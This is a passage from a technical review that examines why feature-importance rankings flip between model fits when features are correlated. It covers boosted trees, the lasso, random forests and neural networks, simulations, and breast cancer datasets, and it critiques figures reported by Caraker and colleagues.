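The formula fails for deeper trees. Caraker and colleagues fit α = 0.30 at depth 3 and 0.60 at depth 6, but a constant would fit the five measurements better at both depths. They give no α for depth 10. Their explanation is that a tree of depth 3 spreads its splits over several members of a group, while in very deep trees the root feature tends to return at lower levels. Chance probably also contributes, because some feature in a group of five will lead even when correlation gives it no advantage. That would account for ratios well above 1 at ρ = 0.3.

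All these models used a learning rate of 1, but the derivation assumes a small one, so the table doesn't show how accurate the formula is under the conditions it was meant for.

A low ratio means that the features have similar split counts, and two features with similar counts can swap places very easily. The low ratios at depth 3 therefore don't support Caraker and colleagues' conclusion that this depth gives the lowest instability among standard settings.

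### When the lasso keeps both features

According to Caraker and colleagues, the lasso selects exactly one feature from each correlated group, so the ratio is infinite at any ρ above zero. A pair of correlated features with equal effects is a counterexample.

Let Y = βX1 + βX2 plus noise, with β > 0 and both features standardized. With unlimited data, the lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus λ(|b1| + |b2|). If both coefficients are positive, setting the derivatives to zero gives

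b1 + ρb2 = β(1 + ρ) − λ,

ρb1 + b2 = β(1 + ρ) − λ.

The solution is b1 = b2 = β − λ/(1 + ρ), and it is unique when ρ is below 1. With β = 1, ρ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, both coefficients are about 0.95 and their ratio is 1. Both become zero together when λ reaches β(1 + ρ), so no value of λ leaves only one of them nonzero.

If the effects differ, each coefficient equals its feature's effect minus λ/(1 + ρ), as long as both results are positive. The lasso drops the weaker feature when its effect is at most λ/(1 + ρ). This threshold falls slightly as the correlation rises, so in the population a positive effect must be slightly smaller for the lasso to drop the feature.

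In a finite sample, the least-squares estimates take the place of the true effects. As shown earlier, collinearity pushes these estimates apart, and if the smaller one falls below about λ/(1 + ρ), the lasso usually sets it to zero. For β = 1, noise of variance 1 and 100 rows, this happens in the following share of datasets:

| ρ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.01% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 18% | 48% |
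| 0.999 | 67% | 82% |

With 1,000 rows, the 18% falls to almost zero. So the lasso drops one of two equally useful features when the correlation is very high relative to the sample size, or when the penalty is heavy.

Apart from ties at zero, the order of the two coefficients reverses between datasets just as often with the lasso as with least squares. While both lasso coefficients are positive, they differ by exactly as much as the least-squares estimates do, whatever the penalty. When the lasso drops one, it drops the one with the smaller least-squares estimate, which can make the other's lead look infinite but doesn't change the order.

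In the extreme case of exact copies, every way of splitting a positive total coefficient among them, with none negative, gives the same predictions and the same lasso penalty. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) propose adding a penalty on the squared coefficients, which is smallest when the split is even. They find that strongly correlated features then tend to enter or leave the model together. In slides on the method, Zou describes the lasso as tending to "select one variable from a group and ignore the others". He also points out that when there are more features than rows, the lasso can select at most as many features as there are rows.

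The elastic net adds a penalty of λ₂/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the lasso. For a pair of correlated features, this multiplies the difference between their coefficients by (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + λ₂) while both remain positive. At ρ = 0.99 and λ₂ = 0.1, the difference becomes 11 times smaller but keeps its sign, so reversals in the ranking are less noticeable but just as frequent. *Random lasso* (2011) notes that pulling the coefficients together also hides real differences between correlated features, especially when their effects have opposite signs.

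A competing feature can keep the second member of a correlated pair out of the model for longer. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, observe that many earlier papers had stated, but none had proved, that the lasso picks one feature from a correlated cluster. In their setting, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and, more weakly, on another feature. The analyst sees two equally noisy copies of the hidden variable. As the penalty decreases from a high value, one of the copies enters the model first, with equal probability for each. Then, with high probability, the weaker feature enters before the other copy.

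The theorem applies only if the noise in the copies shrinks as the dataset grows, so that their correlation approaches 1. It also fails if the hidden variable's effect is too large. Faletto and Bien note that when there are no more features than rows, a small enough penalty can let the whole cluster into the model. These results don't support an infinite ratio at every positive correlation.

Their result does describe what analysts often see with many features and a moderate penalty. If the lasso picks one of q equally good copies at random on each dataset, each copy appears in about 1/q of the fits. Two given copies are then in strictly opposite orders in about 2/q² of pairs of fits, the same formula as for boosting. In one of Faletto and Bien's simulations, with 200 rows and ten such copies among 100 features, the lasso selected the copies less often than many features with weaker effects,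 so ranking features by how often it selected them would have put the best predictors too low.

The lasso's choice among correlated features can change between datasets or subsamples. *Random lasso* likewise expects the selection to change across independent datasets. For fixed data and a fixed penalty, the lasso has a single solution as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Caraker and colleagues say that any feature in a group can be selected because of how the algorithm breaks ties, but exact ties almost never occur with continuous data. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) adds that the lasso may fail to tell an irrelevant feature from a relevant one when the two are highly correlated. This is also a result of limited data, because with unlimited data and only those two features, the lasso would always drop the irrelevant one.

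### Why a forest's balanced scores can still change order

A random forest trains each tree separately, so no tree is fitted to another's errors. Caraker and colleagues reason that each feature in a group therefore gets about T/m splits, with random deviations of order √T. The ratio is then 1 plus a term of order 1/√T and approaches 1 as the forest grows. They call this result informal in one place and proved in another, but the corresponding Lean file contains only documentation.

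The even division holds on average over datasets, but all trees in one forest train on resamples of the same rows, so each tree will be slightly more likely to use one of the two features than the other. Suppose that, on a particular dataset, each of the T trees uses j with probability 0.52 and k with probability 0.48, and that the feature used more often ranks first. The expected lead of j is 0.04T trees, with a standard deviation of about √T. On that dataset, k ranks first with probability about Φ(−0.04√T).

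| Trees | k ahead, same data and new seed | Flip rate, same data | Flip rate, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 45% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.006% | 50% |

Adding trees averages out the randomness of the seed, so with enough trees every seed gives the same order. Chance variation in the sample remains, because it affects every tree. If the features are exchangeable, a new dataset is as likely to favour k as j, so a forest of any size fitted to it reverses the order half the time. The ratio in this example settles at 0.52/0.48, or 1.08, which makes the problem look minor.

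Forest results from *First-Mover Bias* show that a rank correlation over all features can miss changes near the top of a ranking. In simulations with fresh data for each run and a within-group correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.978 between the forests' rankings of 50 features. Averaging SHAP values over about a dozen independently trained boosted models gave 0.977. But agreement on the top five features was 0.375 for the forests and 0.863 for the averaged boosted models. Caraker and colleagues interpret this as forests giving stable but less accurate rankings. However, the top-five measure compares one run with another, so the low value means that the forests' top five were unstable.

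### What remains conditional for neural networks

Caraker and colleagues give no ratio for neural networks. They argue that standard methods for choosing the starting weights treat all inputs alike, so any feature in a group can become the dominant one. Their impossibility result then holds if training produces a dominant feature in each group, but they don't prove that it does.

That condition is unnecessary when the features are exchangeable and each fit uses fresh data, because the earlier symmetry argument also applies to neural networks. When the data are fixed, it is an open question whether the starting weights outweigh any advantage the sample gives one feature over another.

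In the simplest network, a linear model without hidden layers, gradient descent with step size η on half the mean squared error multiplies what remains of the starting difference between the two weights by 1 − η(1 − ρ) at each step. After 1,000 steps with η = 0.1, less than 0.01% of the difference remains at ρ = 0.9, but 37% remains at ρ = 0.99.

Suppose the best weights are both 1, and one seed starts them at 0.3 and −0.2. After 1,000 steps they are about 1.09 and 0.91, and a seed that swaps the starting values reverses their order. The predictions are nearly the same because the sum of the weights settles almost at once. Training for long enough would remove the effect of the seed for any ρ below 1. Networks with hidden layers can have many distinct solutions, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. The separate flat-loss argument for very wide networks is only a conjecture.

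In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues also leave the extension to networks for future work. They expect that averaging scores over different starting weights would cancel arbitrary choices, as averaging does for boosted trees. But they expect networks to need more fits, because more of their solutions predict equally well. Gradient-based scores would add another source of variation, since many depend on a baseline input the analyst must choose. Networks reordered many feature pairs in the breast cancer experiments, but such reversals alone can't show whether one feature dominates each group.

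## Simulations that vary correlation and effect size

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true effects and can change the correlation while holding them fixed. The researcher can also easily generate new datasets to measure how often a ranking reverses on fresh data. The older simulations measured how correlation shifts average scores, and the 2026 ones measured how often rankings reverse.

### Random forests with correlated predictors

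*Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) reports a simulation of 12 predictors with different coefficients, four of them correlated at 0.9. One of the four had no effect on the outcome, but random forests still gave it a clearly positive permutation score. A conditional version of the score reduced the importance given to this predictor. *The Behaviour of Random Forest Permutation-Based Variable Importance Measures under Predictor Correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) added a case in which no predictor had any effect. Correlated predictors got a larger share of the importance when some predictors had an effect, but not when none did.

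Toloşi and Lengauer (2011), in *Classification with Correlated Features*, varied the size of the correlated group and found the opposite tendency. The more members a group had, the lower each one scored, so a strong feature in a large group could rank below a weaker feature that belonged to no group. This happened in random forests and several penalized linear models.

The two findings are compatible because the designs hold different things fixed. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2017), in *Correlation and Variable Importance in Random Forests*, derived the permutation score for normally distributed features whose covariance with the outcome stays the same as the correlation changes. If m features each have covariance τ with the outcome and correlation ρ with one another, each has the coefficient

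τ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

and its permutation score is twice the square of that. For five features at ρ = 0.9, the score is 21 times lower than at ρ = 0. Strobl and colleagues instead fixed the coefficients. The linear formula then gives the same score at every correlation, and what raised the scores of correlated predictors was the way trees substitute one for another.

These results are about average scores, so they don't show how often rankings flip from one fit to the next. A feature can have a badly biased score and still keep its rank in every fit.

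### Flip rates by correlation and effect difference

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues varied both the correlation between two features and the difference between their true coefficients. They found these flip rates, in percent:

| Difference | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 53 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 19 | 44 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
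| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 40 | 48 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 48 |

The first row is about 50% throughout, as the symmetry argument predicts for equal effects and fresh data. In the rows below it, the stability of the order depends heavily on correlation. For effects that differ by 0.3, the order is perfectly stable at ρ = 0.7 but close to random at ρ = 0.95.

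The individual flip rates are rough. They match the shares of disagreeing pairs among 20 fits, where a 2–18 split gives 19%, 5–15 gives 40% and 8–12 gives 50%. A rate of zero means that all 20 fits agreed, which would still happen about 5% of the time if the true minority share were 14%, which implies a flip rate of 24%.

The cells also don't look independent. Seventeen of them are at 48% or more, and 11 of those have exactly an 8–12 split, where fair coins would give about five. This is probably because many cells used the same random draws.

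### Two answers at ρ = 0.9

The same paper contains a second experiment at ρ = 0.9, which Caraker and colleagues call a finer sweep, although it uses the same seven differences. Converted to the number of fits out of 20 in the less common order, the two experiments compare as follows:

| Difference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
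| Second sweep | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They agree for differences of 0 and 0.1 but diverge sharply at larger ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate at 0.2 were the same in both, a result as lopsided as 7 against 0 would occur less than 1% of the time. The next two columns differ in the same direction.

The number of fits doesn't explain it either, since both experiments use 20. How the coefficients were set doesn't seem to matter, because in least squares only their difference counts when both are positive. The second sweep centres them on 1, so a difference of 0.2 means 1.1 and 0.9. The grid may have used 1 and 1.2 instead, since Caraker and colleagues describe its threshold of about 0.9 as "nearly a factor of 2", which fits 1 and 1.9 better than 1.45 and 0.55.

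The remaining possible explanations for the difference in thresholds are the sample size and the noise, which Caraker and colleagues don't state for either experiment. Either could be enough on its own. In least squares, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 takes about 20 times as many rows, or noise with a standard deviation 4.5 times smaller.

The grid's column for ρ = 0.9 in particular may be unreliable. Caraker and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.4 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.9 for ρ = 0.9. Least-squares noise grows by only 41% between those correlations, which would raise the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.57. Boosted trees needn't follow least squares, but a jump that large suggests something else changed between the two columns. A third experiment, with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, also supports the second sweep over the grid. It found no reversals at ρ = 0.95, compared with 27% in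 the grid, but that difference is only 3 fits against 0 and could easily be chance.

A gradual transition could also explain the lack of reversals at larger differences in the second sweep, although Caraker and colleagues conclude that the transition from unstable to stable is "sharp, not gradual". Under one of the two SHAP modes they compared, 4 of the 20 fits reversed the order at a difference of 0.1. If that 20% is the true minority share, the gap-to-noise ratio is 0.84. Doubling the gap raises the ratio to 1.68 and lowers the minority share to 4.6%, at which 20 fits would show no reversals 39% of the time.

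The grid therefore reliably shows only that flips become more common as correlation rises and less common as the difference grows. Its thresholds don't transfer to another dataset, and they don't even match those from a second experiment in the same paper.

### 48% or 19% for a single model

The main rate reported for ordinary boosted models also differs between simulations. In one, Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost on 2,000 rows with 20 features in four groups of five, using 50 seeds per setting. At ρ = 0.9, features in the same group changed order in 48% of pairs of fits, while features in different groups did so in under 2%. In another simulation, with 1,000 rows and ten features in groups of five, the rate for a single model was 18.7%, with a confidence interval from 16.4% to 21.1%.

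The smaller sample should have produced more flips, so it can't be the reason. A difference in measures isn't enough to explain the result either. If 18.7% is an average minority share, the corresponding flip rate is at most 30%.

What changed between fits is a more promising explanation for the 18.7% flip rate. When two features have equal effects, their order flips between fits 50% of the time on fresh data, but the rate can be much lower when only the seed changes. If one feature ranked higher under 90% of seeds and the other under 10%, two fits with different seeds would disagree about 18% of the time.

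The rates at lower correlations support this reading. The second simulation gave 16.0% at ρ = 0.5 and 16.4% at ρ = 0.7, so the rate barely changed with correlation. The grid shows that it would have changed a lot if the effects had been unequal. With equal effects and fixed data, a nearly constant rate is plausible, because correlation increases both how much the sample happens to favor one feature and the noise from the random seed. However, Caraker and colleagues don't say whether each fit in either simulation had its own dataset.

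Two further simulations each used ten features in two groups of five, which makes 20 pairs within groups, and fitted 30 models per setting. In the first, with balanced classes and ρ = 0.8, seven of the 20 pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With three negative cases for each positive one, 19 did, and with five, all 20 did. In the second, at ρ = 0.9, the count rose from 12 pairs with complete data to all 20 when 10% of values were missing at random. In both simulations, less informative data brought more reversals. Thirty fits on fresh data would almost never make an evenly matched pair look stable, so the stable pairs at baseline probably mean that the fits shared data or that the paired features had unequal effects.

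### Tuning the boosted model

Caraker and colleagues also tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3), three tree depths (1, 3 and 6) and three numbers of trees (50, 100 and 500). The lowest flip rate was 38.7%, at ρ = 0.5 with 500 trees of depth 1 and a learning rate of 0.3. At ρ = 0.9, the lowest was 47.2%. The number of trees affected the flip rate most, by about 2.2 percentage points, followed by depth at 1.8 and learning rate at 0.8.

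This makes it unlikely that tuning explains the gap between 48% and 19%. It is weaker evidence about whether tuning can stabilize a ranking. If the features had equal effects and each fit had fresh data, symmetry would put every combination of settings at 50%, so the search could not have found a good one. A more useful test would be a pair with a modest real difference, such as 0.3 at ρ = 0.9, where symmetry would not fix the result at 50% and better settings could reduce the noise.

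A larger search covered 108 configurations at ρ = 0.9, with 20 fits each and groups of two to ten features. The ten worst configurations all contained a pair in which each feature ranked above the other in 10 of the 20 fits. This is weak evidence, because an even split occurs about 18% of the time when either feature is equally likely to rank higher, and a group of ten features has 45 pairs.

### More trees in one model

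In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues tested whether a boosted model concentrates credit on fewer features as it gains more trees. They simulated a group of five equally important features at ρ = 0.9 and measured the top feature's share of the group's total importance, which would be 20% if credit were split evenly. Over 50 repetitions, the share rose steadily as they added trees to a single model. It stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independent models and averaged the scores.

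They read this as the first-chosen feature building on its lead, but a model that fits its sample more closely would show the same growth without any such advantage. The two-feature linear model from the previous section is an example when trained by gradient descent from zero with step size 0.1. At ρ = 0.9, the sum of the coefficients moves 88% of the way to its least-squares value in ten steps, while their difference moves 10% of the way in ten steps, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. When the true effects are equal, that difference is mostly sampling noise, so longer training divides credit less evenly between the features.

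The flat line for the averaged models fits both explanations. Different models favour different features, so averaging evens out the credit regardless of why it was uneven in each model.

### One long model against many independent ones

The main comparison in the same paper used 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome depended on each group's mean, with coefficients ranging from 2.0 for the strongest group to 0 for the weakest, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The paper measured stability as the average rank correlation between 50 runs, each on new data.

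| ρ | Best of 30 tuned models | One long model | Retrained with new seeds, averaged | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

DASH trains 200 models with varied settings, keeps a diverse subset of the accurate ones and averages their SHAP values. A single long model with about 15,000 trees, as many as the 200 models combined, was the least stable at every correlation.

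Caraker and colleagues call this strong evidence that sequential fitting causes the instability, but several details weaken that conclusion. The long model already trailed by 0.018 at ρ = 0, nearly half of its 0.039 deficit at ρ = 0.9. It also predicted much worse, with a typical test error of 0.733 at ρ = 0.9 against 0.613 for the best tuned model, which suggests overfitting. The tree counts were also less closely matched than they appear, because DASH averaged only about 12 of its 200 models, or some 900 trees. A single model with 2,000 trees scored 0.956, practically the same as the best tuned model.

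As Caraker and colleagues state, the long model's stability also doesn't fall monotonically with correlation. It rises from 0.955 to 0.967 before it falls. One reason is that the design strengthens the signal as correlation rises. The mean of five features with correlation ρ has variance (1 + 4ρ)/5, which grows from 0.2 at ρ = 0 to 0.92 at ρ = 0.9, a 4.6-fold increase in signal when the coefficients and noise are fixed. Higher correlation therefore makes the groups easier to order, but it also makes features within a group harder to order, and the stability score combines both effects.

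### What a rank correlation of 0.95 leaves open

All the scores in the table are compatible with coin flips inside every group, since shuffling within the groups would by itself leave the rank correlation at 0.990, as calculated earlier. The formula for two rankings of P features shows why:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences)/(P³ − P).

Shuffling features within their groups gives each feature an average squared rank difference of only 4. The total for all 50 features is 200, which is small relative to the denominator of 124,950 in Spearman's formula. Shuffling reverses half of the 100 within-group pairs on average, but those 50 pairs are a small share of the 1,225 total, and each feature moves only a few ranks.

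In this simulation, the flip rate within groups follows from the symmetry argument and does not need to be measured. It is one half, apart from ties, for both the long model, which scores 0.938, and the averaged models, which score 0.977. The models differ in how far features move in the ranking. A score of 0.938 corresponds to a typical displacement of 5.1 places between two runs, 0.958 to 4.2 and 0.977 to 3.1. Shuffling within groups accounts for 2 of these places.

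The difference is clearer at the top of the list. At ρ = 0.9, agreement between the runs' top-five lists was 0.863 for DASH, but only about 0.55 for the best tuned model and 0.43 for the long one. The leading features can change this much even when the rank correlation is 0.958.

With only two features, rank correlation measures flips directly, because it is either 1 or −1 and its average equals 1 minus twice the flip rate. Caraker and colleagues simulated two features correlated at 0.9, the first with a coefficient of 2 and the second with a coefficient of 0. Stability was 1.000 for every method, so no run reversed the order. The outcome included random noise, but the difference between the two effects was too large for the noise to reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues instead attributed the result to a deterministic process.

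### Data seeds and model seeds

In the crossed design described earlier, data accounted for 37.6% of the best-of-30 procedure's sum of squares, model choice for 40.6%, and interaction and noise for the remaining 21.8%. Seven seeds of each kind are too few to tell whether data or model choice had the larger share.

Shares of a sum of squares differ slightly from shares of the variance in a single new fit, because interaction and noise inflate the sums of squares for data and model choice. Correcting for this attributes about 35% of the variance to data, 38% to model choice and 26% to the rest. In a separate check that agreed with this estimate, fixing the data and changing only the model seed gave a stability of 0.978, which removed roughly half of the shortfall from 1.

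For DASH, the shares were 73.6% for data and 16.2% for model choice. The sum of squares due to model choice fell by 86%, from 0.636 to 0.089. Caraker and colleagues describe the reduction as 60%, but that is the fall in model choice's share. The sum of squares due to data fell much less, from 0.588 to 0.405, because averaging models trained on one dataset can't remove the effects of random variation in that dataset.

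These results don't measure how often two features swap ranks. The sums run over the raw scores of all 50 features, so the most important features dominate them, and a change that raises two scores together counts as much as one that reverses their order. Reversals could be counted directly in the same 49 fits, which include 147 pairs that share a dataset, 147 that share a model seed and 882 that share neither. Comparing the reversal rates of these three sets would show how much the dataset and the model seed each contribute.

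### Less tidy designs

These results depend on equal correlations within separate groups, which are convenient for theory but rare in practice. When Caraker and colleagues let neighbouring groups overlap, the stability of the best tuned model was 0.897. When they added squares, a product and a sine wave to the outcome, that model's stability fell from 0.931 at ρ = 0 to 0.811 at ρ = 0.9, a much steeper drop than in the linear case. The averaged models also lost stability with this nonlinear outcome.

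Correlation isn't always the main influence either. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a simulation of time series in which many features were rolling summaries of the same raw signal. Among features from the same signal, the most unstable pair was a signal and its moving average, which had a correlation of 0.996 and a flip rate of 50.8%. But on average, pairs from the same signal flipped less often (9.2%) than pairs from different groups of signals (13.9%). Unrelated features can have similar importance, which is enough to make their ranking unstable.

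Caraker and colleagues score accuracy against a known truth that they chose to define as an equal division of credit within each group. As they acknowledge, a model that relies on one feature of a group loses points under this rule, even though a ranking with that feature first describes the model correctly. Their accuracy scores therefore partly reward dividing credit evenly.

The largest unknown is how much the effects of correlated features differ in real data. Once the sample size and noise are fixed, a simulation can give the flip rate for an effect difference of 0.2 at ρ = 0.9, but not the number of real feature pairs with effects that close. Finding that number requires repeated fits on real data.

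## Measurements on real datasets

Analysts can refit a model on a real dataset and count how often the ranking changes, even though the features' true effects are unknown. Cancer researchers ran into unstable rankings two decades before the impossibility theorem, when different groups published lists of genes for predicting how breast cancer would progress that shared almost no genes.

### Gene lists with few genes in common

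In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues ranked about 5,000 genes by how strongly their activity in a tumour correlated with whether the cancer spread within five years. The top 70 genes predicted the outcome well, and did so again in a later study of 295 tumours. But a list of 231 genes from the 2002 study shared only 17 with another group's list of 456, and that list shared two with a third group's.

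Patients, laboratories and methods all differed between these studies. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, avoided those differences by applying one method to one dataset, van 't Veer's 96 patients. They drew random subsets of 77 patients and ranked the genes in each. Two top-70 lists shared 33.7 genes on average, although any two subsets shared at least 58 patients. With bootstrap samples, which better imitate independent groups of patients, the average fell to 12.2. Two random 70-gene lists from the 5,852 genes they used would share about 0.8. Lists from new patients would probably overlap even less than the bootstrap lists, because the bootstrap samples all come from the same 96 patients and reflect the same chance differences among them.

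Ein-Dor and colleagues give three reasons why the gene rankings change. Many genes correlate with survival (1,234 in their test), the correlations are similar in size, and each one fluctuates from sample to sample. The top genes have correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, and with 77 patients each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Suppose two genes have true correlations of 0.45 and 0.40 with survival, and the errors in their estimates are independent. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the gap-to-noise ratio is 0.35 and the flip rate is 46%. As in the earlier least-squares examples, the two genes don't have to be correlated with each other for their order to flip.

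They also cut the ranked list into consecutive blocks of 70 genes and built a classifier from each. Seven lower blocks, the last with ranks 701 to 770, predicted as well as the top 70. The comparison is coarse because there were only 19 test patients, but later work is consistent with it. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared 47 published gene lists with random lists of the same length. Only 18 of the 47 were more strongly associated with outcome than the best 5% of random lists. So a list can predict well even if its genes are no more informative than randomly chosen ones.

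Gene lists become more stable with more patients, but slowly. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients each for their lists to share half their genes. Predictions need far fewer samples to become stable. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* pooled 1,418 samples from eight datasets and found that 200–300 samples were enough for 90–95% agreement on the predicted outcomes.

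### Which pairs swap in the Wisconsin data

The Wisconsin breast cancer data have 569 cases and only 30 features, so it is possible to follow individual pairs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on them, each with a new seed and a new split between training and test data, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. ("Worst" in a feature's name means the average of the three largest values in the image.)

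| Pair | Correlation | Fits in the less common order | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 51% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 50% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 47% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 14 of 50 (28%) | 41% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 1 of 50 (2%) | 4% |

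The percentages in the third column must be minority shares, although Caraker and colleagues call them flip rates. The smallest nonzero flip rate across 50 fits is 4%, which occurs when one fit ranks the features differently from the other 49, so the 2% in the column cannot be a flip rate.

Some pairs swap more often than the two pairs with the highest correlation. Worst perimeter and worst area swap in about half of the fits because their average importance scores are also nearly equal, at 0.940 and 0.901. Mean area and mean concave points are strongly correlated too, but one has a clearly higher importance, and their order held in 49 of 50 fits. The gap-to-noise ratio predicts this pattern.

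Caraker and colleagues say that published studies report the first four orders as stable, but don't name the studies. They add that anyone who ranks these features from one model "is reporting an artifact of the training seed". However, every fit had its own training rows as well as its own seed, so the order may be an artifact of either.

### What a count of unstable pairs includes

In these 50 fits, 162 of the 435 pairs (37%) were unstable, which Caraker and colleagues define as having a minority share above 10%. To isolate the effect of the model, they fixed the test set, trained 50 models on the same training data with different seeds, and found 102 unstable pairs (23%). They attribute about 63% of the original instability (102/162) to randomness in training and the rest to changes in the test set.

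The experiment doesn't support that breakdown, because a new split between training and test data changes both sets. The second run also removed the variation in the training rows, so the two counts can't distinguish its effect from that of variation in the test set.

The two counts also seem to use different measures. The highest value in the second run was 0.51, and a minority share cannot exceed 0.50, so this run must have used the share of pairs of fits that disagree. That share exceeds 10% when at least three of the 50 fits differ from the majority, while a minority share exceeds 10% only when at least six do. With the same threshold in both runs, the drop from 162 would have been at least as large and probably larger.

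The number of unstable pairs varied between runs on the same dataset. The two runs described earlier found 67 with fixed data and random row sampling, and 45 with different 80% subsets of the rows and no random sampling. Two more tables list 168 and 180 for XGBoost. The unstable share therefore ranges from 10% to 41% on one dataset with one type of model. Two other programs for boosted trees, LightGBM and CatBoost, gave 183 and 160, so switching programs made little more difference than repeating the experiment with XGBoost.

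The figures for overall agreement are harder to reconcile. The average of 36.6 disagreements between two fits, mentioned earlier, corresponds to a Kendall correlation (1 minus twice the share of disagreeing pairs) of 0.83. But for the run with 67 unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues report a mean Kendall correlation of 0.393, which would mean that two fits disagree on 30% of all pairs on average. If 67 pairs flip at most 47% of the time, as they report, and the other 368 at most 10%, the average disagreement can't exceed 16%. Unless the count left out some pairs, one of these numbers is wrong.

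In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.376 for this dataset. Averaging over models raised it to 0.925. They varied the tuning settings along with the seed, which should lower the agreement, but it is unclear whether that could lower it to 0.376.

### XGBoost's default setting

With row and column sampling switched off, all 50 XGBoost models gave identical rankings whatever the seed. XGBoost's documentation lists 1 as the default for row sampling and for all three column-sampling settings, so every tree gets all the rows and columns. An analyst who keeps the defaults and changes only the seed should therefore see the same ranking every time. Caraker and colleagues say that the identical rankings are not a limitation in practice, but they refer to "the XGBoost default (subsample=0.8)", which contradicts the documentation.

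The mistake affects Caraker and colleagues' sample code for finding unstable pairs. The code trains 25 models on the same data, changing only the seed and leaving the sampling settings at their defaults. The models should therefore be identical, and the score difference for each pair will have a standard deviation of zero. The test statistic divides by that standard deviation, so it is infinite for any pair with unequal scores, and the code flags no pairs as unstable. Someone who ran it on the Wisconsin data would conclude that worst perimeter and worst area have a perfectly stable order.

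To get a meaningful result, the analyst has to turn on sampling or, better, fit each model to a different resample of the rows. Resampling the rows also captures variation in the data, which matters more to someone who wants to know whether the ranking would hold in a new study.

### Can collinearity explain 91%?

Caraker and colleagues repeated the Wisconsin comparison with two other importance scores, an approximation of SAGE and a simplified version of Boruta. SAGE uses Shapley's formula to divide a model's predictive performance among the features, and Boruta compares each feature with shuffled copies.

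| Score | Unstable pairs of 435 |
|---|---|
| SHAP for trees (TreeSHAP) | 180 (41%) |
| Permutation importance | 396 (91%) |
| SAGE, approximate | 401 (92%) |
| Boruta-like | 411 (94%) |

They conclude that collinearity, rather than the choice of score, drives the instability, but their own grouping of the features contradicts this. They report that 301 of the 435 pairs (69.2%) lie within a correlated group. With 30 features, this is only possible if one group has 25 features, another has two, and three features are on their own. Permutation importance gives 396 unstable pairs, so at least 95 of them must combine features that don't share a group. The group of 25 is also very broad, since it contains 300 pairs and only 21 pairs in the whole dataset have a correlation above 0.9.

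The paper uses the same grouping to derive a "lower bound" on how often two fits disagree, assuming that each fit is equally likely to rank either feature in a same-group pair higher. Since 69.2% of all pairs share a group, the bound is half of that, or 34.6% of all pairs. The observed average is 36.6 disagreements, only 8.4% of all pairs. Most features that share a group in these data are therefore far from interchangeable, at least under SHAP.

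A more likely reason for the 91% is that most permutation scores are close to zero. When 30 features carry much the same information, a model can lose any one of them with little effect on its error, so the scores are tiny and their order is random. If all the unstable pairs came from one block of features that swap freely, the block would have to include 28 or 29 of the 30 features. Collinearity still matters in this explanation, because redundancy makes the scores small. But it acts on the feature set as a whole, so two features can swap places without being correlated with each other.

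Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 175 (97%) were also unstable under permutation importance. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the same pairs are unstable under both scores, because 221 of the other 255 pairs (87%) were also unstable under permutation importance. The correlation between flip rates under the two scores is 0.46, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the other. Features that barely matter would also produce such an overlap.

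Caraker and colleagues suggest that SHAP is steadier because it averages over many combinations of features, but SAGE does the same and was about as unstable as permutation importance. Mean absolute SHAP measures how much the model's output moves, while the other scores depend on the model's errors or on a comparison with noise. This difference fits all four results better. A feature can move the output noticeably without measurably improving the predictions. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data, and a plot of the average scores with their standard deviations would do much to settle it.

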